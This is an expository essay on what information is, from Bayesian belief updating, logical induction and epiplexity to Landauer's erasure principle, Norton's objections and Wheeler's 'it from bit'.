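| How unexpected was this positive result? | Surprisal | 4.29 bits |
| What should the doctor now believe? | Posterior probability of disease | 2% |
| How far should the result move the doctor's belief about the disease? | Information gain | 0.06 bits |
| How much should the doctor expect to learn about the disease before seeing the result? | Expected information gain | 0.0043 bits |

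Questions such as "How much information is there in this scan?" cause trouble because they don't specify a purpose. A hospital buying storage and a doctor looking for a tumour need different answers, and one can increase while the other decreases. Random noise in the scanner makes the image harder to compress, so the image takes up more storage, but the noise also makes the tumour harder to see.

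## Beliefs that change through reasoning alone

A doctor who thinks that a positive test makes a rare disease 95% likely can correct this to 2% with a few minutes of arithmetic. The doctor's belief changes a great deal, and for a good reason, without any new test result or message. Caticha's definition doesn't count the calculation as informative, though it seems natural to call it that, because an ideally rational agent would already have put the probability at 2%.

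The rules of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A theorem follows from anything an agent is certain of, so an agent who obeys the rules must be certain of every theorem, however long its proof. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

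### Caticha's answer

In *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism*, Caticha argues that limited computing power is not information, because it may affect a numerical approximation to an integral but not the integral's value. Similarly, it affects how real people and computers reason, but not how ideal agents do, since they have already "fully processed" what they learned.

This is partly right. A flat calculator battery is not evidence about the patient, and 2% is the correct answer whether or not the doctor can work it out. But the principle of minimal updating requires an agent with no new information to keep its beliefs. That is harmless if the agent has finished thinking, but it would forbid the doctor who said 95% from correcting the mistake, so the principle can't be advice for people who still have thinking to do.

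The comparison with an integral also assumes that a rough answer is close to the right one, which isn't always so. Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π has no reason to favour any of the ten possibilities, so they should give a probability of 10% to its being a 7. After computing it, they should give 100% or 0%. These probabilities are the same as for the keys and the empty pocket, so the information gain is again 3.32 bits if the digit is a 7 and 0.15 bits if it isn't. The ideal agent gains nothing in either case, because its probability was never 10%.

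The 10% degree of belief doesn't approximate 0 or 1 the way 0.33 approximates 1/3. It is still much more sensible than 90%, and Caticha's answer doesn't explain why, since an ideal agent would hold neither belief. Caticha's own example, a degree of belief about a far-off digit of π, works only for an agent who hasn't done the calculation.

### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers met the same problem in the theory of semantic information, which measures a statement by the possibilities it excludes. The conclusion of a valid argument excludes only possibilities the premises already exclude, so it adds nothing to them. In 1973 Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction". As D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) recount in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, Hintikka imagined a clever student asking, "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?" Carl Hempel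 had already answered in 1945 that a theorem may be psychologically new to us but is never objectively new, and Caticha's answer is similar.

Hintikka distinguished depth information, which deduction never increases and which in general nobody can calculate, from surface information, which can be calculated. Surface information increases when an argument brings in new individuals, much as a geometer might draw an extra line to prove something about a triangle. But the two kinds coincide in propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if", so reasoning there would still be uninformative on this account.

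D'Agostino and Floridi doubt that even propositional logic is so trivial. A truth table can show whether any argument in it is valid, but the table needs a row for every way the basic statements could be true or false. With 60 basic statements, a computer checking a billion rows a second would take more than 36 years. Quicker methods work in many cases, but most computer scientists believe that no method is quick in every case. D'Agostino and Floridi argue that it is odd to say the premises already gave us the information in the conclusion if nobody can derive that conclusion in practice.

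D'Agostino and Floridi propose grading arguments by what a reasoner has to suppose along the way. If a patient has either flu or pneumonia, and doesn't have flu, the conclusion that it is pneumonia uses only what the premises state. A second argument might start from the premises that the patient has one or the other, that flu would require rest, and that pneumonia would too. To conclude that the patient needs rest, the reasoner has to suppose something the premises don't state, such as that it is flu, and see what follows. D'Agostino and Floridi call such a supposition "virtual information". The depth of an argument is the number of suppositions the reasoner must nest inside one another. For any fixed depth there is a practical method of checking arguments, and as the depth increases the system approaches classical logic. The conclusion about rest is therefore new to an agent limited to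 depth 0, but not to one who can reason at depth 1.

*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) extends this approach to degrees of belief. At a given depth, an agent's belief in "A or B" may differ from the sum of its beliefs in A and in B, even if A and B can't both be true. As the depth increases, its beliefs approach ordinary probabilities. This is a precise account of an agent who hasn't thought for long enough. But a limit on depth only restricts which arguments the agent can use, so it doesn't by itself lead the agent to assign 10% to each possible value of a digit it can't work out.

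### Probabilities that change with thought

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem of logical omniscience in 1950 and proposed a weaker consistency requirement for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967. One way to weaken the requirement is to let an agent ignore that A implies B until the agent has proved it. Its probability that a digit is a 7 can then rise from 10% on Monday to 100% on Tuesday, after a night of calculation. But the weaker rule doesn't determine Monday's probability, which could equally be 90%.

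Betting arguments don't immediately help. A standard argument for the rules of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. But as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can do this just by knowing a logical fact that the customer doesn't. A bookmaker who has looked up the digit and found that it isn't a 7 can charge 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. By this standard, anyone who hasn't worked out all of mathematics is irrational.

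Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by limiting the bookmaker as well. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day, the reasoner sets new prices, traders buy or sell at those prices, and a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a list.

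A trader's holdings are valued under every labelling of statements as true or false that respects words like "and" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all time and all these labellings, their losses are bounded but their gains aren't. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if the time they take to choose each day's strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. A reasoner who meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

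The reasoner might set prices for a list of ever more distant digits of π, each too far along for the traders to compute in the time they have. If it keeps the price of a share in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader can sell one share, wait for the slow process to settle the question, and then sell another. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader collects 30 cents each time and pays out $1 one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. The total profit grows without limit as the trades continue. If the price stayed at 3 cents, a trader could profit by buying. Only a price that approaches 10 cents protects the reasoner, provided that no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits.

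Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, includes more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this combined trader has nothing to gain. They also prove that the price of every statement approaches a limit, because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept rising and falling. These limits obey the laws of probability.

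A logical inductor can give a high price to theorems long before anybody proves them. If a computer can quickly write out a series of theorems that are slow to prove, the inductor eventually prices each new one close to $1 by the day it appears. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the work on logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty, and contrasts it with a simpler market that pays out when somebody proves a statement. Prices in that market would reflect whether a statement can be proved. If nobody could prove a statement or its negation, shares in both would be worthless, whereas a logical inductor's prices for the two still approach a total of $1.

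The criterion's weakness is that it applies only in the long run. If the prices were changed on any finite number of days, the market would still satisfy it. So it gives a reason to adopt 10% as a policy for distant digits, but doesn't require anyone to assign 10% to any particular digit today. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical and point out that it doesn't determine what is worth thinking about.

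### V-information

Other researchers have kept closer to Shannon and asked how much a limited observer can get out of some data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family V of predictors that the observer is allowed to use. They then find the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the family can achieve for an unknown Y, first without some data X and then with it. The difference is the V-information from X to Y:

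I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If the family contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose a position is picked at random beyond the trillionth digit of π. Let X be the position and Y the digit at that position. The position determines the digit, so the mutual information is about 3.32 bits, which is how much someone who knew π by heart would learn about the digit from the position. Now let V contain only short programs that answer within a second. Presumably none of them can do better than assigning each digit a probability of 10%, with or without the position, so the V-information is about zero. If someone does the long calculation and supplies the digit instead of the position, a program in V only has to copy it, so the V-information rises to about 3.32 bits.

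Under the data processing inequality, a theorem in Shannon's theory, processing X cannot increase its mutual information with Y. Xu and colleagues describe V-information as violating this inequality, as when a message is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, on the grounds that processing only makes existing information more usable. This seems the better description. The mutual information in the example stayed at 3.32 bits after the calculation while a different quantity rose, so Shannon's theorem still holds.

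V-information also depends heavily on which predictors the family V includes. If V allowed long programs, one with a stored table of digits could answer within a second, and the V-information from the position would be 3.32 bits from the start, even though somebody would have had to compile the table. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, arguing that a limit on the time needed to use a predictor leaves out the time needed to find it.

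### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues fix a time limit instead. Among the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, they look for the one with the smallest value of

length of the program + expected surprisal of the data under the program

with both in bits. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, and represents the structure that an observer with that much time can find. The expected surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, which represents what still looks random. For television static, the best program is a very short one that treats every dot as a fair coin toss. Almost all of the 10,000 bits in each frame are therefore time-bounded entropy, and the epiplexity is close to zero.

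Processing can increase either quantity. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string of digits. If the seed has 1,000 binary digits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 1,000 bits, because the seed determines the output. But if the generator is secure, an observer without the seed can't distinguish the output from coin tosses in any reasonable time. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy of this output is close to its full length. Its epiplexity stays near zero, because it contains nothing the observer can learn.

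Their evidence that processing can increase epiplexity comes from experiments with cellular automata. A cellular automaton here is a row of cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 and made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, and by Shannon's measure none of them can add information to the starting row.

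These values are estimates because nobody can search every program. The simplest method measures the area between a model's error curve during training and its final error, so a model that keeps improving for a long time counts as having absorbed a lot.

More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. When the researchers let models work through rule 54 one step at a time, those with enough computing power suddenly did much better, probably because they had found the rule itself. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, because the rule is much shorter than the collection of patterns weaker models had to learn. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated market crises, which can teach a risk model a lot unless the model already has the simulator's code. High epiplexity may therefore mean that an observer has to learn many shortcuts because it can't do the direct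 calculation.

### Extending the definition or replacing its agent

Depth-bounded logic and logical induction can both keep the wording of Caticha's definition. A newly proved theorem rules out possibilities that the agent was still considering, so it constrains the agent's beliefs much as a test result does. But information now depends on how much reasoning the agent has done. A proof may be information for a student but not for the teacher who set it as an exercise. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) holds that real agents with growing resources can approximate the ideal one indefinitely, and both theories approach the classical standard in the limit. They are best seen as incomplete extensions of the definition. Many different sets of prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, so a prior and a proof don't determine a posterior as a prior and a constraint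 usually do under the ME method.

V-information and epiplexity replace the ideal agent with a limited one. V-information measures how well such an observer could predict the data, and epiplexity measures how long a program it would need. Both are calculated from the data's true distribution, which an agent usually doesn't know, and neither determines what a particular person should believe after reading a proof. They are closer to Shannon's theory with a less capable receiver than to an account of rational belief.

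One of Finzi and colleagues' results does bear on Caticha's answer, however. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A model that predicts the product from the primes and also obeys Bayes' theorem could work backwards to the primes. Finzi and colleagues prove that if functions like this are hard to reverse, no efficient model that fits one in the easy direction can satisfy Bayes' theorem. Such an agent has to break one of the rules that define an ideal reasoner, so it differs from the ideal by more than small rounding errors. Caticha can still use the ideal agent to say that the doctor's answer should be 2%. But an agent who has to act before finishing a calculation needs some other standard, and logical induction so far provides one only for the long run.

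## Information stored in physical systems and the cost of erasing it

A long calculation needs memory for its intermediate results, and once that memory is full, the reasoner has to erase some of it before continuing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing memory releases a minimum amount of heat, however well designed the machine is. Physicists often cite this as a reason to say that information is physical.

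### What it means for a system to "carry" information

Caticha explains that when physicists say a system carries information about itself, they are treating its actual state like a message picked from all the states it could be in. The amount of information therefore depends on which states count as different. The capacitor in a computer's memory cell can hold many numbers of electrons, but engineers sort these into two groups, 0 and 1, so the cell holds one bit. If they could reliably tell four levels of charge apart, the same capacitor would hold two bits.

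"Information is physical" can be a modest claim or a strong one. The modest claim, which is roughly Landauer's, is that storing or sending information requires a physical object, so the laws of physics limit what people can do with it. The strong claim is that information is itself a physical quantity, like energy or electric charge.

### Szilard's one-molecule engine

The link between information and heat goes back to James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a demon operating a trapdoor between two chambers of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, making one chamber hot and the other cold without doing any work. This would violate the second law of thermodynamics. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a cylinder with walls at a constant temperature T.

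1. The operator slides a partition into the middle of the cylinder, trapping the molecule in one half.
2. The operator finds out which half it is in.
3. The operator pushes a piston into the empty half, which takes no effort because nothing is there to resist, then connects the piston to a weight and removes the partition.
4. The molecule keeps hitting the piston and slowly drives it back, which lifts the weight. The molecule loses energy in these collisions, but the warm walls replace it.

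A one-molecule gas in a volume v has an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As the gas expands from half the cylinder's volume V to the whole of it, the work done is

∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln(V / (V/2)) = kT ln 2

The cylinder is now back in its initial state, and heat from the walls has turned entirely into work. If nothing else has changed, the operator could repeat the cycle forever and power a factory with heat from the air.

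The operator has to know which side the molecule is on, because the piston must go on the other. Szilard therefore concluded that finding this out must create at least as much entropy as the engine removes. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, later argued that the measurement can in principle be made without creating entropy. But the operator still has a record of the result and has to clear it before the next cycle. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, note that Oliver Penrose reached the same solution independently.

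### Landauer's principle

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 by a procedure that works in either case. The cell's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. If they are at temperature T, this means that they receive at least

kT ln 2

of heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Clearing a gigabyte would release at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, roughly enough to lift a mosquito by a thousandth of a millimetre. In Szilard's engine, clearing the record costs exactly as much as the engine gained.

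The principle applies to operations whose output does not determine their input. Resetting a cell to 0 is one example, since the cell could have held either digit before. Swapping 0 and 1 loses no information, so the principle sets no minimum on the heat it releases.

### Measuring the heat

The first full test came half a century later, in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012). The experiment used a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in water. A laser beam switched rapidly between two points, creating two "wells" where the bead tended to stay. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1. The barrier between them was more than 8 kT high, enough to hold the bead in place for about 50 minutes on average.

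To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. The heat was far too small to measure with a thermometer, so they calculated it from the bead's path and the force on it, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles. Slower erasures released less heat, and the average levelled off at kT ln 2. Single runs sometimes released less than that, or even absorbed heat, when a random kick from the water pushed the bead towards the chosen well.

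Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, fitted a curve to the results and estimated the limit for infinitely slow erasure at 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical 0.693 kT. The estimate depends on some approximations. They counted only the runs in which the bead ended in the correct well, and they didn't measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which was about 10% of the limit in simulations.

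In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) tested faster erasure, using a tiny cantilever instead of a bead. The cantilever is like a diving board and vibrates about 1,090 times a second in air. Their laboratory had already come within 1% of the limit with such a device by taking about a fifth of a second per erasure. The new erasures lasted from half a vibration to 20 vibrations. For slow erasures, the work above the limit is inversely proportional to the time taken. By their formula, an erasure lasting 20 vibrations, or 18 milliseconds, takes about 0.90 kT of work, 30% above the limit.

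An erasure shorter than about two vibrations leaves no time for heat to escape, so the memory itself warms up, and the minimum energy needed rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT plus the extra energy needed to erase quickly. Barros and colleagues used machine learning to find better ways of moving the wells. At these speeds the standard procedure often left the cantilever in the wrong well, but the learned procedures failed once in 100 to 1,000 attempts and used much less energy.

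Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, tested the kind of cell that most computers use for their main memory. They used a silicon device that could count single electrons on its capacitor. The heat stayed above the limit even when they gave each step as much time as it needed, and it rose as they made the erasure more reliable. In the setting they describe in most detail, the heat was about 4.3 kT, six times the limit, according to their model, which fits the measurements well.

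This is because a cell of this kind has only one well. The transistor holds a stored 0 or 1 as a charge that would otherwise drift back to the middle. The first step of erasure releases the charge all at once, and going slowly afterwards doesn't recover the lost energy. So some devices can never reach the minimum of kT ln 2. That minimum also applies only when the two states are alike. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), erasing a bit stored in two unequal wells can take less than kT ln 2 of work. This doesn't break the second law, because moving the bead into a roomier well raises its entropy, which offsets part of the entropy lost in erasure.

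### Norton's objections

The philosopher of science John Norton has criticised the proofs of Landauer's principle for two decades. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, Norton (2025) accepts that erasure dissipates energy but denies that this has anything to do with information.

Norton distinguishes two requirements for erasure. Szilard's is that a single procedure must work whatever the memory holds. Bennett's is that the procedure must leave the surroundings in the same state whatever the memory held, since otherwise a trace of the data survives elsewhere. An erasure that meets only Szilard's condition need not dissipate any heat. For instance, if the memory is the left-right position of a molecule in a cylinder, turning the cylinder 90 degrees clears it, but the molecule's height now records the old value.

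If the erasure must meet both conditions, Norton derives a minimum entropy increase from mechanics. Under the laws of motion, the volume of a set of possible states never shrinks, so the states that began as "left" and those that began as "right" must occupy separate parts of the final condition. The final condition must therefore have at least twice the volume of either set, and its entropy must be at least k ln 2 greater. This minimum applies whether the stored content was "left" or "right", and it does not depend on how probable either was.

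The usual proofs of Landauer's principle give a memory cell extra entropy because nobody knows what it holds. Norton calls this a fallacy. A molecule behind a partition can't reach the other half of the cylinder, so its entropy is that of a gas confined to one half, whether or not anyone knows which half. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) similarly objects that assigning equal probabilities to the cell's possible states would be right only if random fluctuations had been given time to destroy the data.

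Norton also argues that no procedure can get near the minimum. At the scale of molecules, a process that creates entropy ΔS is only e^(ΔS/k) times as likely to be found complete as undone. With ΔS = k ln 2, the odds of completion are 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 require creating 3k of entropy, over four times as much, and a dependable memory needs far better odds.

Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, replies with a proof that allows for fluctuations and doesn't assume that any process is perfectly reversible. If a single procedure takes n distinguishable states to the same final state, with average dissipations δ₁ to δₙ, then

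Σ e^(−δᵢ/k) ≤ 1

For two states, both dissipations can equal k ln 2, or one can be smaller if the other is larger. For example, if erasing a 0 dissipates only 0.1k, erasing a 1 must dissipate at least 2.35k. Myrvold adds that fluctuations don't prevent anyone from approaching the limit, because it applies to averages. The heat may vary widely from run to run, but its average can get as close to the minimum as one likes if the operator works slowly enough.

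The bead and cantilever experiments support Myrvold on this point. But Norton's calculation covers everything involved in the process, while Myrvold and the experimenters treat the sources of the controlling forces as outside the system. The laser that held the bead had a power of at least 15 milliwatts, so over 40 seconds it delivered more than half a joule, about 10²⁰ times the heat the researchers were trying to detect. Landauer's limit therefore seems sound as a limit on the heat that leaves the memory, but Norton may still be right that no complete machine could operate near that limit.

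Another objection, from Norton and John Earman, is that Landauer's principle can't defend the second law against Maxwell's demon if the principle's proof relies on the second law. Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, considers this among the objections with the most merit. Myrvold partly answers it by deriving both the principle and a statistical version of the second law from the same theorem. On that account, the theorem rules out the demon, and Landauer's principle identifies where in the cycle the heat appears.

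### Manzotti's argument that information is not a thing

Even if the principle is true, it may not show that information is physical in the strong sense. In *A Deflationary Account of Information in Terms of Probability*, Manzotti (2025) argues that information is only a convenient way of describing physical objects.

Manzotti's best example is an empty desk. Suppose he has agreed with Jane that anything left on the desk means he won't be home for dinner. If he is equally likely to be home or not, the empty desk gives her one bit. Under another code, an empty desk, a yellow hat, a sweatshirt and a Spider-Man mug stand for four equally likely messages, so the empty desk gives her two bits. No physical measurement of the desk could reveal the difference. Manzotti says that information, unlike mass, is calculated from assumptions about what else might have happened rather than measured.

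He also argues that real things have effects, and that a full description of a row of dominoes and how they fall leaves no effects for the information "in" them to explain. He compares this information to a centre of mass, which is useful in calculations although there may be nothing at that point. On this view, Landauer showed only that changing certain physical structures takes energy, and had assumed from the start that those structures contained information.

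Finally, Manzotti rewrites Shannon's entropy as the logarithm of a product of probabilities. For outcomes with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, he divides each into parts of size 1/6 and gets

H = −(1/6) log(1/6 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 1.459 bits

which is also what Shannon's formula gives. The algebra is correct, but it proves little. Shannon's formula was a function of probabilities all along, and being a function of other quantities doesn't make something unreal. Speed is only distance divided by time, yet it matters a great deal in a car crash.

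The desk example is more persuasive because changing the code changes the number of bits without changing the desk. It counts against the strong claim that information is a quantity like charge, but not against the modest claim, since Jane still needs a desk to carry the information. It is also consistent with Caticha's definition of information as a constraint on belief rather than a substance.

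### A cell that one agent has read

Suppose the laboratory's computer stores the result of the test for the rare disease in a cell with two wells, where 1 means positive. The doctor has read the result and knows it is 1. A technician who is about to reset the cell to 0 hasn't read it and knows only that 5.1% of results are positive. The entropy of the cell's contents is zero for the doctor and 0.29 bits for the technician, and someone who knew nothing about the test might say it is one bit. If entropy sets the minimum heat released by the reset, we need to know whose entropy to use.

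If an erasure procedure releases kT ln 2 of heat whichever value the memory holds, it does so regardless of what anyone knows about that value. Bérut and colleagues (2015), for example, knew where the bead was at the start of every run, but they point out that their procedure made no use of this knowledge, so it didn't reduce the heat released by erasure.

Knowing what a cell holds reduces the heat of erasing it only if someone acts on that knowledge. The doctor could choose a procedure that moves a 1 to 0 slowly enough to make the heat as small as desired. But this procedure suits only a cell that holds a 1, so it fails Szilard's condition, and the doctor still has a record of the result. Barros and colleagues imagine a demon that reads the cantilever's state and moves it only if necessary. They assume that reading takes no energy, but that eventually clearing the demon's memory takes kT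 ln 2. Clearing the doctor's record would likewise take energy later.

The technician can also reduce the average heat released. Before lowering the barrier, the machine could raise the energy of the 1 well until a bead free to move would spend only 5.1% of its time there. Completing the erasure slowly would then release 0.05 kT of heat if the cell held a 0 and 3.0 kT if it held a 1. Each figure is kT times the surprisal of that content in natural units. The average is 0.20 kT, less than a third of kT ln 2. Norton knows of no single procedure that achieves this with Szilard's cylinder, and objects that the different amounts of heat would leave a trace of the data. Raising the energy of one well seems to work as a single procedure, but it doesn't meet Bennett's condition.

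If the technician is wrong and half the results are positive, the average rises to 1.5 kT. The excess over kT ln 2 is kT times the relative entropy, in nats, of the actual frequencies to the technician's probabilities. The mistaken belief causes this extra heat only because someone built the machine to match it.

The energy needed for a particular reset depends on the procedure and the memory cell's actual content, not on the probabilities anyone assigns to that content. The designer's probabilities affect which procedure appears to need the least energy, and the frequencies of 0s and 1s determine the average energy needed over many resets.

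### Whether entropy belongs to the system

Jaynes thought that thermodynamic entropy belongs to a description of a system, and measures what someone who knows only large-scale quantities, such as volume and temperature, doesn't know about the molecules. In *Historical and Conceptual Foundations of Information Physics*, Anta Pulido (2021) describes Jaynes's programme as identifying entropy with information, and concludes that such ideas have added little to the physics of heat. Norton holds that entropy belongs to the system's state and would be the same even if nobody had ever described the system.

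Norton and a follower of Jaynes would describe the reset of the laboratory's cell differently. Suppose that the cell's two possible contents are equally likely as far as the technician knows, and that the machine releases kT ln 2 of heat. The follower of Jaynes would say that, for the technician, the cell began with an entropy of k ln 2 and the machine moved it into the room, so total entropy stayed the same. For the doctor, who knew the content, the cell had no such entropy, so the machine created k ln 2. Norton would say that the machine created k ln 2 whatever anyone knew about the cell. All of them expect the same heat, but they disagree about whether any of it was avoidable.

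Jaynes's view is attractive because two chemists can assign different entropy changes to the same process without either making a mistake in the calculation. Suppose each half of a box holds half a mole of a different gas at the same pressure, and the partition between them is removed. A chemist who can't tell the gases apart will say that nothing has changed. Another, who has a membrane that lets only one of them through, will say that their entropy has increased, and that mixing them slowly through the membrane could have produced up to 1.7 kilojoules of work at room temperature.

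The relevant difference between these chemists is the membrane, however, since someone who merely believed that the gases were different would get no work out of them. Myrvold therefore defines entropy relative to the available operations. This seems the best way to combine the two views. Entropy depends on the describer to the extent that people choose which variables to control, but once they have chosen, their beliefs don't affect the heat they measure. Chemists can publish tables of entropy because they nearly always make the same choice.

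### State, cost or belief

When somebody makes a claim about information in a physical system, it helps to ask what evidence would settle it.

| Claim | What it concerns | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "The cell holds a 1." | The device's state | Reading the cell |
| "The drive holds a terabyte." | The states that the device can be in | Counting those it can reliably keep apart |
| "Resetting the cell releases at least kT ln 2." | A cost in energy | The temperature, the procedure and how much of the apparatus to include |
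| "The doctor should now think the disease 2% likely." | What someone ought to believe | The prior and the test's error rates |

Some claims confuse information stored in a physical system with information that changes rational belief. "The technician destroyed the information" is true of the memory cell, which no longer shows whether the test was positive, and resetting it will have warmed the room very slightly. But the doctor read the result before the reset and should still put the probability of disease at 2%.

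## Wheeler's "it from bit" and physics as inference

Landauer argued that information always needs a physical object to carry it. The physicist John Archibald Wheeler thought instead that physical things depend on information. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, he divided his working life into three periods: "Everything is Particles", "Everything is Fields" and "Everything is Information". His slogan for the last period was "it from bit", where an "it" is any physical thing, such as a particle, a field of force or spacetime. Wheeler (1989) wrote in *Information, Physics, Quantum* that every it derives "its function, its meaning, its very existence" from the answers to yes-or-no questions, which people obtain with apparatus.

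One of Wheeler's examples is the question of whether a photon detector clicked during a certain second. If it did, people say that a photon travelled from the source to the detector. Wheeler regards the click as the only hard fact, and thinks that talk of the photon existing in between overstates it.

Another example is a magnetic field. Electrons pass through two slits in a screen, with the field shut in between the two routes so that they never touch it. Counters behind the screen record where each electron arrives. Many such records build up a pattern of stripes, which moves sideways when somebody switches the field on. The size of the shift gives the strength of the field:

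2π × (shift, in stripes) = electron charge × magnetic flux / ħc

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. The experimenter has measured a field using only yes-or-no records.

The last example is a black hole, whose entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon. Each bit takes up about 2.77 Planck areas of the horizon, and a Planck area is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres. A black hole with the mass of the Sun therefore has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ bits, which is the number of binary digits needed to specify which of the possible arrangements of matter formed it.

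The black hole example fits Wheeler's thesis badly. Nobody outside can find out how the black hole formed, and Wheeler describes its area as a measure of lost information. Its bits count possible states, as a disk drive's terabytes do, rather than answers that any apparatus has obtained. In the other two examples somebody does obtain the answers, but the clicks might only be evidence of a photon or a field that would exist without them. Wheeler needed quantum theory to show that the photon or field depends on the clicks.

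### Questions that seem to create their answers

Suppose a photon is certain to pass a vertical polarizing filter. If an experimenter turns the filter by 45 degrees, such photons pass half the time, apparently at random. Niels Bohr, with whom Wheeler had worked in Copenhagen, held that the question of a photon's polarization at 45 degrees has no answer until an apparatus measures it. An apparatus that measures polarization at one of these angles cannot measure it at the other at the same time.

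Wheeler compared this to a party game. He once had to guess a word by asking yes-or-no questions, not knowing that his friends had agreed not to choose one. Each friend could answer as they liked, as long as some word fitted all the answers so far. The game ended at "cloud", a word that his questions and their answers had together determined.

Wheeler extended the idea to the past with delayed-choice experiments. Light from a distant quasar can reach Earth by passing either side of a galaxy, whose gravity bends it. Astronomers could point one detector at each image, and each photon would then seem to have come by one route. They could instead combine the two beams and look for interference, which seems to require that each photon took both routes. They can make this choice billions of years after the light passed the galaxy. He concluded that the photon had no definite history until the telescope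 registered it, and that "what we call the past is built on bits".

Laboratory versions of the experiment agree with quantum theory, but this conclusion doesn't follow from them. In pilot-wave theory, which makes the same predictions, a real wave takes both routes whatever the experimenter decides later. After a talk on the subject, the physicist N. G. van Kampen asked Wheeler whether he meant that the observer influences the object. Wheeler replied that the observer doesn't influence the past, but chooses a question and so decides which feature of the object they will have "the right to make a clear statement" about. That is a much weaker claim than saying that the object exists because of the question.

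Wheeler avoids consciousness in his 1989 paper, although Scientific American's *Do Our Questions Create the World?* connects it with his universe. He treats an observer as someone who operates a device and helps to establish meaning, and meaning as the joint product of the evidence available to people who communicate. He allows that computers might one day qualify as observers, and wonders about ants. From the radiation left over from the Big Bang, he estimates that the universe contains 8 × 10⁸⁸ bits. This is far more than people have ever obtained, so he relies on future observers, over billions of years, to supply the rest. He says that this requirement makes his idea refutable, though it's hard to see how anyone could count the bits.

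### Wheeler's bits and Caticha's constraints

Wheeler and Caticha both connect information with questions and put it at the centre of physics. They disagree about what it is.

For Caticha, information is about something other than itself, as a positive test result is about whether a patient is ill. Wheeler holds that everything physical has an "immaterial source and explanation", so for him there is nothing more basic for information at the deepest level to be about.

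Wheeler treats information as coming in discrete units. He rejects continuous quantities except as idealizations and wants to translate all of physics into bits. Yet he celebrates the lack of a clear definition of "bit", and asks whether it is as definite as a digit in a string or as flexible as a mathematical proof, which one can divide into as many steps as one likes. By contrast, a constraint such as "the expected value is 4.5" doesn't have to consist of yes-or-no answers, and Caticha sees no need to say how much information it contains.

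Wheeler's account and the epistemic definition also differ over whose questions count. Wheeler imagines a scientist who photographs the track that a heavy nucleus left in a rock a billion years ago. Before the scientist can tell anybody, an asteroid destroys the laboratory, the records and the scientist. Wheeler says the photograph contributed nothing to meaning. On the epistemic definition, the photograph was information as soon as the scientist had reason to accept it, because the definition requires only one rational agent.

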